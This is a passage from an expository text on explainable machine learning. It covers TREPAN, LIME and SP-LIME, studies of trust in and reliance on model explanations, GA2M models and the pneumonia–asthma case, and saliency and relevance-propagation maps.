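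Craven and Shavlik set two rules for when TREPAN stops growing a tree. A node becomes a leaf, which gives a final answer instead of another test, once TREPAN estimates with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the cases reaching it belong to one class. The whole tree can also have at most 15 tests, the number in a full tree four levels deep. They describe this limit as a way to control comprehensibility, since a tree that matched the network closely might be very large.

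### What the trees achieved

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets. One described 303 heart patients with 13 features each. Another recorded the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 15 issues, with one especially informative vote removed to make the task harder. The other two contained DNA sequences. In one, the task was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, and in the other it was to recognise regions that code for proteins.

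They compared the extracted trees with those of two programs that learned directly from the data. C4.5 was a widely used tree-learning program with ordinary single-feature tests, and ID2-of-3 used m-of-n tests like TREPAN's. All the figures are percentages on cases held back from training:

| Dataset | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
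| Heart disease | 71.0 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 84.4 | 83.5 | 87.6 | 90.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein coding | 90.3 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 92.4 |
| Congressional votes | 89.2 | 87.8 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 95.9 |

On the heart data, the network was 13.5 points more accurate than C4.5, and the tree TREPAN extracted from the network was 10.8 points more accurate than C4.5. The m-of-n tests cannot account for most of the tree's gain, because ID2-of-3 also used them and reached only 74.6%. The gain more likely came from the network, which could label as many generated patients as TREPAN needed. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those of C4.5 and ID2-of-3 on all four datasets, though the difference on the promoters data was not statistically significant.

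Eshbaugh's later experiment with insurance costs had the opposite result, with a linear surrogate doing worse than a linear model fitted directly to the costs. The two results are compatible because a linear formula has few numbers to estimate and so gains little from extra cases. Extra cases help a tree more, since it keeps dividing its data and soon has too few cases in each branch. The heart result is also relevant to Rudin's claim that simple models can usually match complex ones on tables of meaningful features. A fairly readable tree within three points of the network existed, but the standard program failed to find it from a few hundred patients.

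The importance of the fidelity figures depends on how the tree is used. A hospital that replaced the network with the tree would care only about the tree's 81.8% accuracy. If it kept the network and used the tree to check it, the tree would misdescribe the network's answer for about six in every hundred patients. On the promoters, the tree disagreed with the network in one case in seven, and it matched the correct answers more often than it matched the network. That tree might interest a biologist, but it would be a poor tool for auditing the network.

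Craven and Shavlik also set out to show that the trees were comprehensible. They acknowledged that comprehensibility is "problematic to measure" and used tree size instead. TREPAN's trees had the fewest tests on every dataset, averaging 11.8 on the heart data against 17.5 for C4.5. An m-of-n test takes more reading than an ordinary one, so they also counted every condition listed inside the tests. TREPAN's heart trees were slightly larger than C4.5's by this count, at 20.8 against 17.5. Its promoter trees were about twice as large as C4.5's, while its protein-coding trees were less than a quarter of the size, at 36 against 155. They concluded that the extracted trees were as comprehensible as ordinary ones.

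The experiments give good evidence that TREPAN's trees were accurate, and mostly faithful and small. But counting conditions to measure size treats a 3-of-5 test as no harder to read than five ordinary tests, although the reader has to keep a tally and there are ten ways to reach three. These measurements also could not show whether anyone could use the trees to validate a network or discover something about heart disease, and no cardiologist was asked to read one of the heart trees.

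### Whether smaller means easier to understand

Researchers still measure a model's comprehensibility by its size, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues define it that way in their 2023 review. Michael Pazzani objected to this in 2000, writing that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only thing that matters.

Alex Freitas took up the objection in his 2014 position paper, *Comprehensible Classification Models*. He argued that researchers should judge classifiers by comprehensibility as well as accuracy, and he compared five kinds of model on this basis, including trees, rules and decision tables. He also described the drawbacks of using size as the only measure of comprehensibility, mainly that size depends on the number of symbols in a model and not on their meaning. For example, two trees for the lender could have the same number of tests,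 but one could approve applicants who earn 35,000 and refuse otherwise identical applicants who earn 45,000. A loan officer would find that tree baffling, even though it is the same size as the other. Freitas therefore discussed monotonicity constraints, which force a model to respect known directions of effect, such as that more income never hurts an application. Pazzani and colleagues had found in 2001 that experts were more willing to accept rules that obeyed such constraints.

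Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish three properties that people tend to group under the word "comprehensible". They call a model comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it to new cases, a definition they take from *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A model is justifiable if it fits what the user already knows, and plausible if the user is likely to accept it as an explanation. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is comprehensible because it is easy to apply, but it is not justifiable because it conflicts with what people know about the weather.

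The case for small models is strongest on the first property. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Huysmans and colleagues had people answer questions using models of different sizes. With larger models, people gave fewer correct answers, took longer and felt less confident, although the link was weaker in parts of the study. In 2016, Piltaver and colleagues found a clear, similar relationship for decision trees. These experiments partly answer Pazzani by showing that size can affect how well people use a model, but they do not show that size is the only factor.

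Medical experts have found learned rules more plausible when researchers added supporting factors that the rules did not need for their predictions. This fits a distinction Michalski made in 1983 between discriminative and characteristic rules. A discriminative rule gives just enough to tell one class from the others, for instance that an animal with a trunk is an elephant. A characteristic rule lists what members of the class have in common, so it adds that elephants are heavy, large and grey, with big ears and tusks. The discriminative rule is quicker to apply, but the characteristic rule gives a much better idea of what an elephant is.

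The two kinds of rule can cover almost the same cases. On a standard dataset of mushrooms, one version of a learning program produced the rule that a mushroom with a foul odour is poisonous, which correctly covered 2,160 mushrooms. Another version produced a rule with five conditions, including a white veil, closely spaced gills and a single ring, which correctly covered 2,192. Neither rule classified an edible mushroom as poisonous. The first rule has far fewer conditions, but Fürnkranz and colleagues thought longer rules like the second looked more convincing.

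They tested this impression on 390 people recruited through a crowdsourcing website. The experiments used 158 pairs of learned rules about mushrooms, films, the quality of life in cities and traffic accidents in different countries. Each pair typically set a short rule against a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. Participants rated which rule was more plausible on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The researchers collected 2,958 judgments across five experiments, not all of them about length. They found no evidence that people preferred the shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas people weakly preferred the longer ones.

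Fürnkranz and colleagues deliberately used participants who were not experts. They chose topics that people could understand but could not reliably judge, and told participants that they did not have to check whether the rules were correct. The study measured how convincing people find a rule when they have to rely on common sense. It did not test whether participants could apply longer rules as accurately as shorter ones, so it does not contradict the experiments by Huysmans and Piltaver.

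The researchers connect their finding to known biases in human judgment, such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed statement as more likely than a shorter statement it contains. If such a bias explains the preference, people may find a rule more convincing because of extra conditions that don't make it more accurate. A designer who wanted users to accept a model would then have a reason to make its rules longer, but someone sorting mushrooms by hand would still do better with the rule about smell.

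## Explaining to support trust

The physicians in the 1981 Stanford survey wanted programs that explained their advice, and researchers have continued to cite trust as a reason to explain models. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes trust the main purpose of its method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), on the premise that people will not use a model or a prediction they do not trust.

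Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction and trusting a model. Trusting a prediction means trusting one output enough to act on it, as when a doctor treats a patient for flu because a program suggested it. Trusting a model means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use, and a hospital has to decide whether it does before installing the program.

People usually decide whether to trust a model by its accuracy on cases held back from training. This can mislead, because the held-back cases often share the quirks of the training cases. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the answer. A model that used the ID would do well in testing and badly on new patients. The problem would be hard to spot from the model's predictions, but obvious from an explanation that listed the ID as a reason.

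### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME fits a local surrogate around the case in question. It first describes the case in parts that a person can recognise, which are words for a text and patches of similar neighbouring pixels for an image. Each part gets a 1 if it is present and a 0 if it is absent, even if the black box works from something less readable. LIME then takes four steps:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the case by removing parts at random, which means deleting words or greying out patches.
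2. It runs every copy through the black box and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a linear formula to the weighted results, using only a few of the parts.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal of this procedure as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the case and f is the black box, so f(x) is, for example, the probability that a review is positive. G is a family of readable models, such as all linear formulas, and g is one of them. The function πₓ measures how near an altered copy is to x. L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω measures how complex g is. The explanation, ξ(x), is the g that makes the sum of L and Ω smallest, which is what "argmin" means.

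For their own experiments they chose

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros that describes a copy. D is a distance, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls as the distance grows. Ω is zero for a formula with at most K parts and infinite for a longer one. Solving this exactly would take too long, so LIME first selects K parts with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and then fits the weights of those parts by least squares.

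An invented review that consists of the words "not good" is short enough to work through. There are only four possible copies, including the original:

| Copy | Black box: probability positive | Nearness weight | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| good | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| (no words) | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.97 |

The best-fitting formula is 0.97 − 0.66 × "not" − 0.16 × "good". It stays within 0.1 of the black box on the three nearest copies and is far off on the empty one, which has little weight in the fit. LIME would therefore list both words as evidence against a positive review. This is faithful here even for "good", though it looks wrong, because deleting "good" from "not good" raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40. But a reader would be mistaken to conclude that the model treats "good" this way in general.

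The choice of parts also limits what LIME can explain. If a model labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro", no patch of the image explains the label. Some black boxes are also so nonlinear, even close to the case being explained, that no linear formula fits. LIME can at least measure how well its formula fits the model on the altered copies and report this to the user. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models simple enough to read directly, which used at most ten features for any one case. LIME recovered more than 90% of the features those models had used.

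### How SP-LIME chooses cases to show

Someone deciding whether to trust a whole model needs to see more than one explanation but will not read hundreds. SP-LIME (SP stands for "submodular pick") chooses a small number of cases whose explanations together cover the features that most influence the model's predictions.

It runs LIME on every case in a collection and enters the results in a grid W, with a row for each case and a column for each word. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the size of word j's weight in the explanation of case i, ignoring its sign. Each word then gets an overall importance,

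Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ),

which is higher for words that help to explain many cases. The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. A word counts only once, so a second explanation with the same words adds nothing. If SP-LIME has already picked a post that LIME explained by "Posting" and "Host", it will pass over another such post in favour of one with new words.

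Finding the set with the highest coverage is too slow for large collections. SP-LIME therefore adds one case at a time, always choosing the one that increases coverage the most, until it has B cases. Because a case never adds more coverage later than it would have added earlier, this method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

### What the LIME studies found

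Ribeiro and colleagues ran three studies with people, two of which used a classifier trained to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in online discussion groups. The classifier got 94.0% of the held-out posts right, partly by using words from the message headers. "Posting", for instance, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The researchers trained a second classifier after deleting many such words by hand. It scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects (69.0%, compared with 57.3% for the original).

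In the first study, crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of religion saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. Each worker saw six documents, with up to six words in each explanation. The researchers compared LIME with a simpler method that removes influential words until the prediction changes, and SP-LIME's choice of documents with a random choice. Each of the four combinations had 100 workers. Workers were good at picking the better classifier under all four, and did best with LIME and SP-LIME together. Choosing by accuracy on the held-back posts would have meant choosing the worse classifier.

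The second study tested whether crowdworkers could improve the worse classifier by marking words for it to ignore. Ten workers each looked at ten explained posts and marked words, and the researchers retrained a separate classifier for each worker. Five new workers then worked on each of those ten classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which gave 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and it rose more when SP-LIME had chosen the posts. Each line of classifiers took about 11 minutes of human work. The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove. With SP-LIME, an average of 200 words were removed, and 174 of these were marked by at least half of the workers.

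For the third study the researchers trained a bad classifier on purpose. They gave it 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to answer "wolf" whenever it found snow. They then showed 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine-learning course, ten of its predictions. Two were wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same pictures again with LIME's explanations, and answered once more:

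| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no control group, so a second look at the pictures may account for part of the change, though probably not for a change this large. A bigger limitation is that distrust was the right answer, so the study could not show whether students would have kept their trust in a good classifier. None of the three studies asked people to decide case by case whether to follow or overrule a model. Ribeiro and colleagues did test trust in individual predictions, but with simulated users programmed to recognise every untrustworthy feature.

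### A feeling, a behaviour and a skill

Researchers have used "trust" to mean a feeling, a willingness to accept advice, or appropriate reliance, which is following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

Some papers measure trust by asking people whether they feel it. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, clinicians rated whether explanations had increased their trust in a model's predictions, on a five-point scale with zero as neutral. The average was 0.54 for feature attributions, 0.37 for counterfactual explanations and 0.30 for rules. These ratings don't show whether the trust was justified, because clinicians could give the same ratings to explanations of a bad model.

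Willingness to accept advice shows in what people do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a standard measure of it in one of their studies of apartment prices:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's estimate − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, learns that the model predicts $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. People's confidence in a model may not match how closely they follow it. In the first study, participants reported slightly more confidence in the two-feature model with visible weights than in the eight-feature model without them, but followed it no more closely.

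Neither measure is enough to establish appropriate reliance. A person who always copies the model has a weight of advice of 1 whether the model is right or wrong. To test for appropriate reliance, researchers need cases with known answers, including some that the model gets wrong, and must count the cases it gets right separately from those it gets wrong.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust always involves risk. A loan officer can trust a credit score only if she knows that it might be wrong and that a default would cost the lender money. She must also trust the model to do something specific, such as predict correctly or not discriminate by race. The paper calls this a contract. A model is trustworthy if it can fulfill the contract, and a person's trust is warranted only if it results from the model's trustworthiness.

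Their example is a program with a polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce good interfaces and good models, so the interface is a sign of quality. But a user who trusts the program because of its interface would trust it just as much if somebody secretly made the model worse. That trust is unwarranted, even if the model is good and never fails the user. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the related point that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

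Under this definition, researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, changing the quality of the model, and measuring trust again. The more trust changes with the model's quality, the more of it was warranted. The husky study is incomplete by this standard because the researchers didn't replace the classifier with one that recognised wolves. The study with two religion classifiers comes closer, because the classifiers differed in quality and people preferred the better one.

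Jacovi and colleagues also describe what an explanation could add to a track record. A model might answer a yes-or-no question about loan applicants correctly only half the time, which is no better than chance. If an explanation showed that the model is usually right about one group of applicants and usually wrong about another, a user would know when to follow it, even though its accuracy had not changed.

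An explanation can support trust only if users understand the model's real reasoning and have some idea of what good reasoning would look like. Someone with no medical knowledge cannot judge a diagnostic decision tree, however short it is. Users who lack either kind of understanding must base their trust on evidence about the model's behaviour, such as test results or an expert's assurance.

### Whether reliability is enough

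Some philosophers think that such evidence is all anyone needs. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, reviews their arguments and finds them inconclusive. Alex London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Evidence that it did work justified prescribing it, and London thinks people should choose algorithms on the same basis. Buijsman replies that aspirin is a treatment, whereas a diagnostic model makes or supports a decision. A doctor who cannot explain how aspirin works can still give reasons for prescribing it to a particular patient, and colleagues can examine those reasons.

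Scott Robbins raises an objection that applies directly to LIME, arguing that an explanation helps only if the user already knows which reasons are acceptable, and that anyone who knew this could write those reasons into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. Buijsman answers that people can often recognise good reasons without being able to write them down as rules. For example, most people can tell whether someone is driving well, though few could specify how to drive. Similarly, the crowdworkers in the religion study could see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but they could not have written a program to classify the posts.

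Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma object that an explanation tool also needs checking, so the demand for transparency never ends. Their objection is somewhat persuasive for surrogate models, but less so for counterfactual explanations, which are easy to check.

Even if a model's reliability is enough to justify adopting it, it doesn't help the user judge an individual case. A doctor who knows that a program is right 84% of the time cannot tell from that figure whether it is wrong about today's patient. Explanations might help the doctor judge this, and experiments can test whether they do.

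### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

In the first of the four apartment studies, people who saw the model's weights were worse at correcting its mistakes. But in the third, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 new participants estimate all the prices before they saw the model, and then let them revise. This time, people who saw the weights corrected the bad predictions about as well as people who did not. The researchers suspect that having to make their own estimates first led participants to look properly at each apartment. Seeing the weights of a simple model still did not raise the weight of advice, and it did not matter whether the advice came from a "model" or a "human expert".

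On ordinary apartments, participants in the first two studies would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. This is common in research on explanations, and *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows why it is a problem. The paper reviews earlier experiments in which explanations appeared to help people make decisions, and in nearly all of them the model was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the model 74.6%, and the model alone 87.0%. Anything that made people defer to such a model would have improved their score, whether or not they understood it.

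Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US Law School Admission Test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, close to people's unaided accuracy in pilot tests. About 100 people took part in each condition. They received bonuses for high accuracy, but could not earn the top bonuses on the reviews by copying the model.

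The comparison condition showed the model's answer and its confidence, and the other conditions added an explanation. For some of the reviews, LIME chose which words to highlight. Some participants saw only the evidence for the model's answer, and others also saw the evidence against it. An "adaptive" version added the evidence against it only when the model's confidence was low. The researchers, who included Ribeiro, also wrote some explanations by hand, in case the automatic ones were too poor to help.

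On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Adding LIME's highlights for the model's answer gave 88%, which was not a significant difference. None of the explanations, including those written by people, significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

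The averages hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% on the cases the model got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were easy to see, so participants learned to be wary. The adaptive version made people agree less with the model when it was unsure, but they then had to find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not improve.

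Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether the explanations improved accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-written adaptive explanations found the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. However, the first group was not significantly more accurate.

### Agreement and accuracy in newer experiments

Even where explanations do raise accuracy, the gain may come entirely from agreeing more often. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right in a share p of cases. A person's accuracy is then

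p × (how often they follow right advice) + (1 − p) × (how often they overrule wrong advice).

If a model is right with probability p, and an explanation raises the rate at which people agree with it by d, whether its advice is right or wrong, their accuracy changes by p × d − (1 − p) × d = (2p − 1) × d. This is a gain whenever the model is right more than half the time. With p = 0.75, a rise of ten percentage points in agreement raises accuracy by five points, even though people have become no better at telling good advice from bad.

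Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found nearly this pattern in an experiment with 240 people. Participants decided whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right on exactly 75% of the cars. Some of them also read a short explanation that the model had written. These are the percentages with and without explanations:

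| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 69.9 | 74.6 |
| Overruled the advice when it was wrong | 40.0 | 37.7 |
| Made the correct decision overall | 62.4 | 65.4 |

The overall gain was statistically significant, but the small drop in how often people overruled wrong advice was not. So explanations helped people decide correctly, but there is no sign that they helped anyone spot an error. Participants who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%, higher than any group achieved.

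The experiment also tested another kind of transparency by showing some participants what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. The researchers had selected the cars so that the model's advice was no more accurate when these two assessments agreed than when they conflicted. Participants still took agreement as a reason to accept the advice and made little use of disagreement. Across all the cars, those who saw the separate assessments overruled wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for those who did not.

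Other studies found similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right alone, 49.8% after seeing the model's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the stage of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's estimate cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce it further. The effect of explanations varied widely between clinicians, helping some and making others worse. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved, so these clinicians seem to have judged the value of explanations better than the beer reviewers had.

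*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles, expressing each effect as a difference in average accuracy divided by the spread among participants. People who had a model's advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52, a moderate effect. Most of that gain could come from the advice, since they did better than people who had the advice alone by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

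Even that figure may be too high. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation, whether feature attributions, similar examples or counterfactuals, made no clear difference. Haag's analysis covers overall accuracy, so it cannot show how much of the small gain came from catching the model's errors and how much from agreeing with it more.

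Some of the evidence is positive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the system's competence, although three of these also reported problems such as over-reliance. The review also describes a study in which explanations improved a combined score for accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Explanations can therefore support appropriate reliance in some settings, but designers cannot assume that they will. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that a persuasive explanation can mislead the people who rely on it.

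The distinction between trusting a prediction and trusting a model helps reconcile these results with the LIME studies. The students in the husky study were judging a model whose fault was the same in every picture, and once LIME had highlighted the snow, they could recognise it as irrelevant. The people reading beer reviews were judging one prediction at a time. When the model misread a review, LIME typically highlighted words that did sound positive or negative, so the highlighting gave no sign that the prediction was wrong. Explanations have worked best when a model has a consistent fault that people can recognise, which is also the situation an engineer faces when trying to repair a model.

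## Explaining to find and correct faults

An engineer who suspects that a model has a fault must find it, work out what caused it, and change the model without breaking anything else. MYCIN's developers could display a rule with the RULE command and then rewrite it. Nobody can do that with a weight inside a neural network, so people who debug learned models usually either train a model they can read and edit, or keep the black box and search feature attributions for signs that it relies on the wrong things.

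### Models with a graph for each feature

The hypothetical lender's formula gives each feature one weight, so every extra 10,000 of income has the same effect. In many real relationships, the effect varies across the feature's range. Among adults with pneumonia, for example, the risk of dying is flat between the ages of 18 and 50, rises slowly until the mid-sixties, and then rises quickly. A generalised additive model (GAM), which statisticians invented in the 1980s, replaces each weight with a curve. The model still adds up one contribution per feature, and a reader can look up each contribution on a graph.

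A GAM misses effects that depend on two features together. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, therefore added terms for a small number of pairs. They called the result a GA2M, and it has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

In a model that predicts which patients will die, E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), a scale on which the model can add contributions. β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fᵢⱼ gives a value for each combination of features i and j, which the software displays as a heat map. In a pneumonia model, one fᵢⱼ term covers age and cancer. For patients without cancer, risk rises with age, but among patients with cancer, risk is highest for the youngest. Two separate curves could not express this, because adding a fixed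 amount for cancer would only shift the age curve up or down.

A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Suppose a patient is 86, which adds 0.35, and has a fever above 41.5°C, which adds about 1. If nothing else contributes, the total is −0.85, and the predicted risk is 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.85), or about 30%.

Most of the difficulty in training a GA2M is in choosing the pairs of features, since 46 features already make 1,035 pairs. Lou and colleagues first fit the single-feature curves and calculate the remaining errors. For each pair, they then split each feature at one point, which divides the cases into four groups, and predict the average remaining error in each group. They rank the pairs by how much the best split improves the predictions. This is fast enough for up to thousands of features, but not for millions.

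### The pneumonia model and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used a GA2M to revisit a problem that had troubled a large medical project in the mid-1990s. The project had tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

Neural networks made the best predictions. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On one dataset the networks scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is a linear formula for the log odds of death. The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

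The reason came from a less accurate program that learned if-then rules from the same kind of data. One of its rules stated that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalls that the team took the rule to the project's doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern. They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, so hospitals would have admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma also tend to notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients:

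asthma → faster and more intensive care → fewer deaths → the model learns that asthma lowers risk

The pattern becomes dangerous when a hospital uses the model to decide whom to admit. The model would recommend sending asthma patients home without the intensive care that had made them look safe. Testing on held-out patients could not reveal the problem, because those with asthma had received the same care. A model that learned this pattern would even score better on the test than one that did not.

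The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received extra care, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression instead. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

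For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on data from 14,199 of the original patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They also tested it on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These are the AUC scores on held-back patients:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
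| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The GA2M was about as accurate as the best black boxes in the comparison. It also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, and its graphs revealed similar patterns that the rule-learning program had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to protect patients, probably for the same reason as asthma. An odd shape in the heart-rate graph led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The records used a zero for any rate that staff had not measured or had assumed to be normal, and 91% of patients had a zero.

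An expert can correct the asthma term by deleting its graph or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the graph does not push predictions up or down overall, because the software sets every graph to average zero across the training patients. Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data before training. He does not explain why, but one likely reason is that the model could attribute part of the same pattern to related features, such as wheezing, where it would be harder to see.

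In his slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana shows that the same GA2M can divide an effect between a feature's own graph and its pair terms in many ways. Someone who corrects the asthma graph must therefore also check any pair that includes asthma. They must use medical judgement to decide how high to redraw the line, since finding this from data would require leaving people with asthma untreated to see how many died. The paper reports no trial of an edited model on patients.

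Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on the model's purpose. As Caruana points out, an insurer that wants to forecast deaths under current care should keep the term because it makes the forecast more accurate. The graph is the same for the hospital and the insurer, so only someone who knows how they will use the model can judge whether the term is a fault.

The case is good evidence that readers can find a serious fault in a readable model. It is weaker evidence about the neural networks, since nobody confirmed what they had learned. It also involved few enough features for people to inspect every graph. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues instead took three patients and looked at the six terms that added most to each one's predicted risk. People inspecting a model this way could easily miss a harmful term that affected only a few patients.

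### Tracing a prediction back to pixels

Graphs of single features don't help with photographs. No one can tell from the brightness of one pixel whether a picture shows a horse, because the horse could be anywhere in the frame. People who debug image classifiers have mostly used post-hoc attributions instead, displayed as a map of the pixels that mattered to the prediction.

The simplest kind is the gradient saliency map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to deep networks. Let S(I) be the score that a network gives to a class, such as "horse", for an image I. Close to a particular image I₀, a linear formula approximates the score:

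S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The gradient w has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, which measures how fast the score changes as that value changes. The computer calculates all the entries in one backward pass through the network. It then ignores their signs, keeps the largest of each pixel's three entries, and draws the result as a map. For the invented lender's formula, the gradient would be 0.5 for income and −1 for missed payments for every applicant. A network's gradient differs from image to image, so the map is a local explanation.

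Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition and did not propose them for finding faults. Their network had learned only from labels for whole images, and their method located objects wrongly in 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner.

A gradient measures what would happen if a pixel changed slightly, which is different from how much the pixel contributed to the score. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to measure the contribution. Their method starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

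Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j. The total relevance is the same at every layer, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the score.

Suppose a tiny network gives a score of 14, of which 6 comes from one hidden unit and 8 from another. The first unit received two thirds of its input from pixel A and one third from pixel B, so it passes 4 back to A and 2 to B. The second received a quarter of its input from B and the rest from pixel C, so it passes 2 back to B and 6 to C. The relevances are then 4 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C, which add up to 14. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that many other ways of dividing the score would also preserve the total, and that some would be meaningless, so preserving the total does not by itself make a map correct.

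### The classifier that recognised horses by a tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used relevance propagation to compare two image classifiers, one a neural network and the other based on the older technique of Fisher vectors. Both were very accurate on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, including its pictures of horses.

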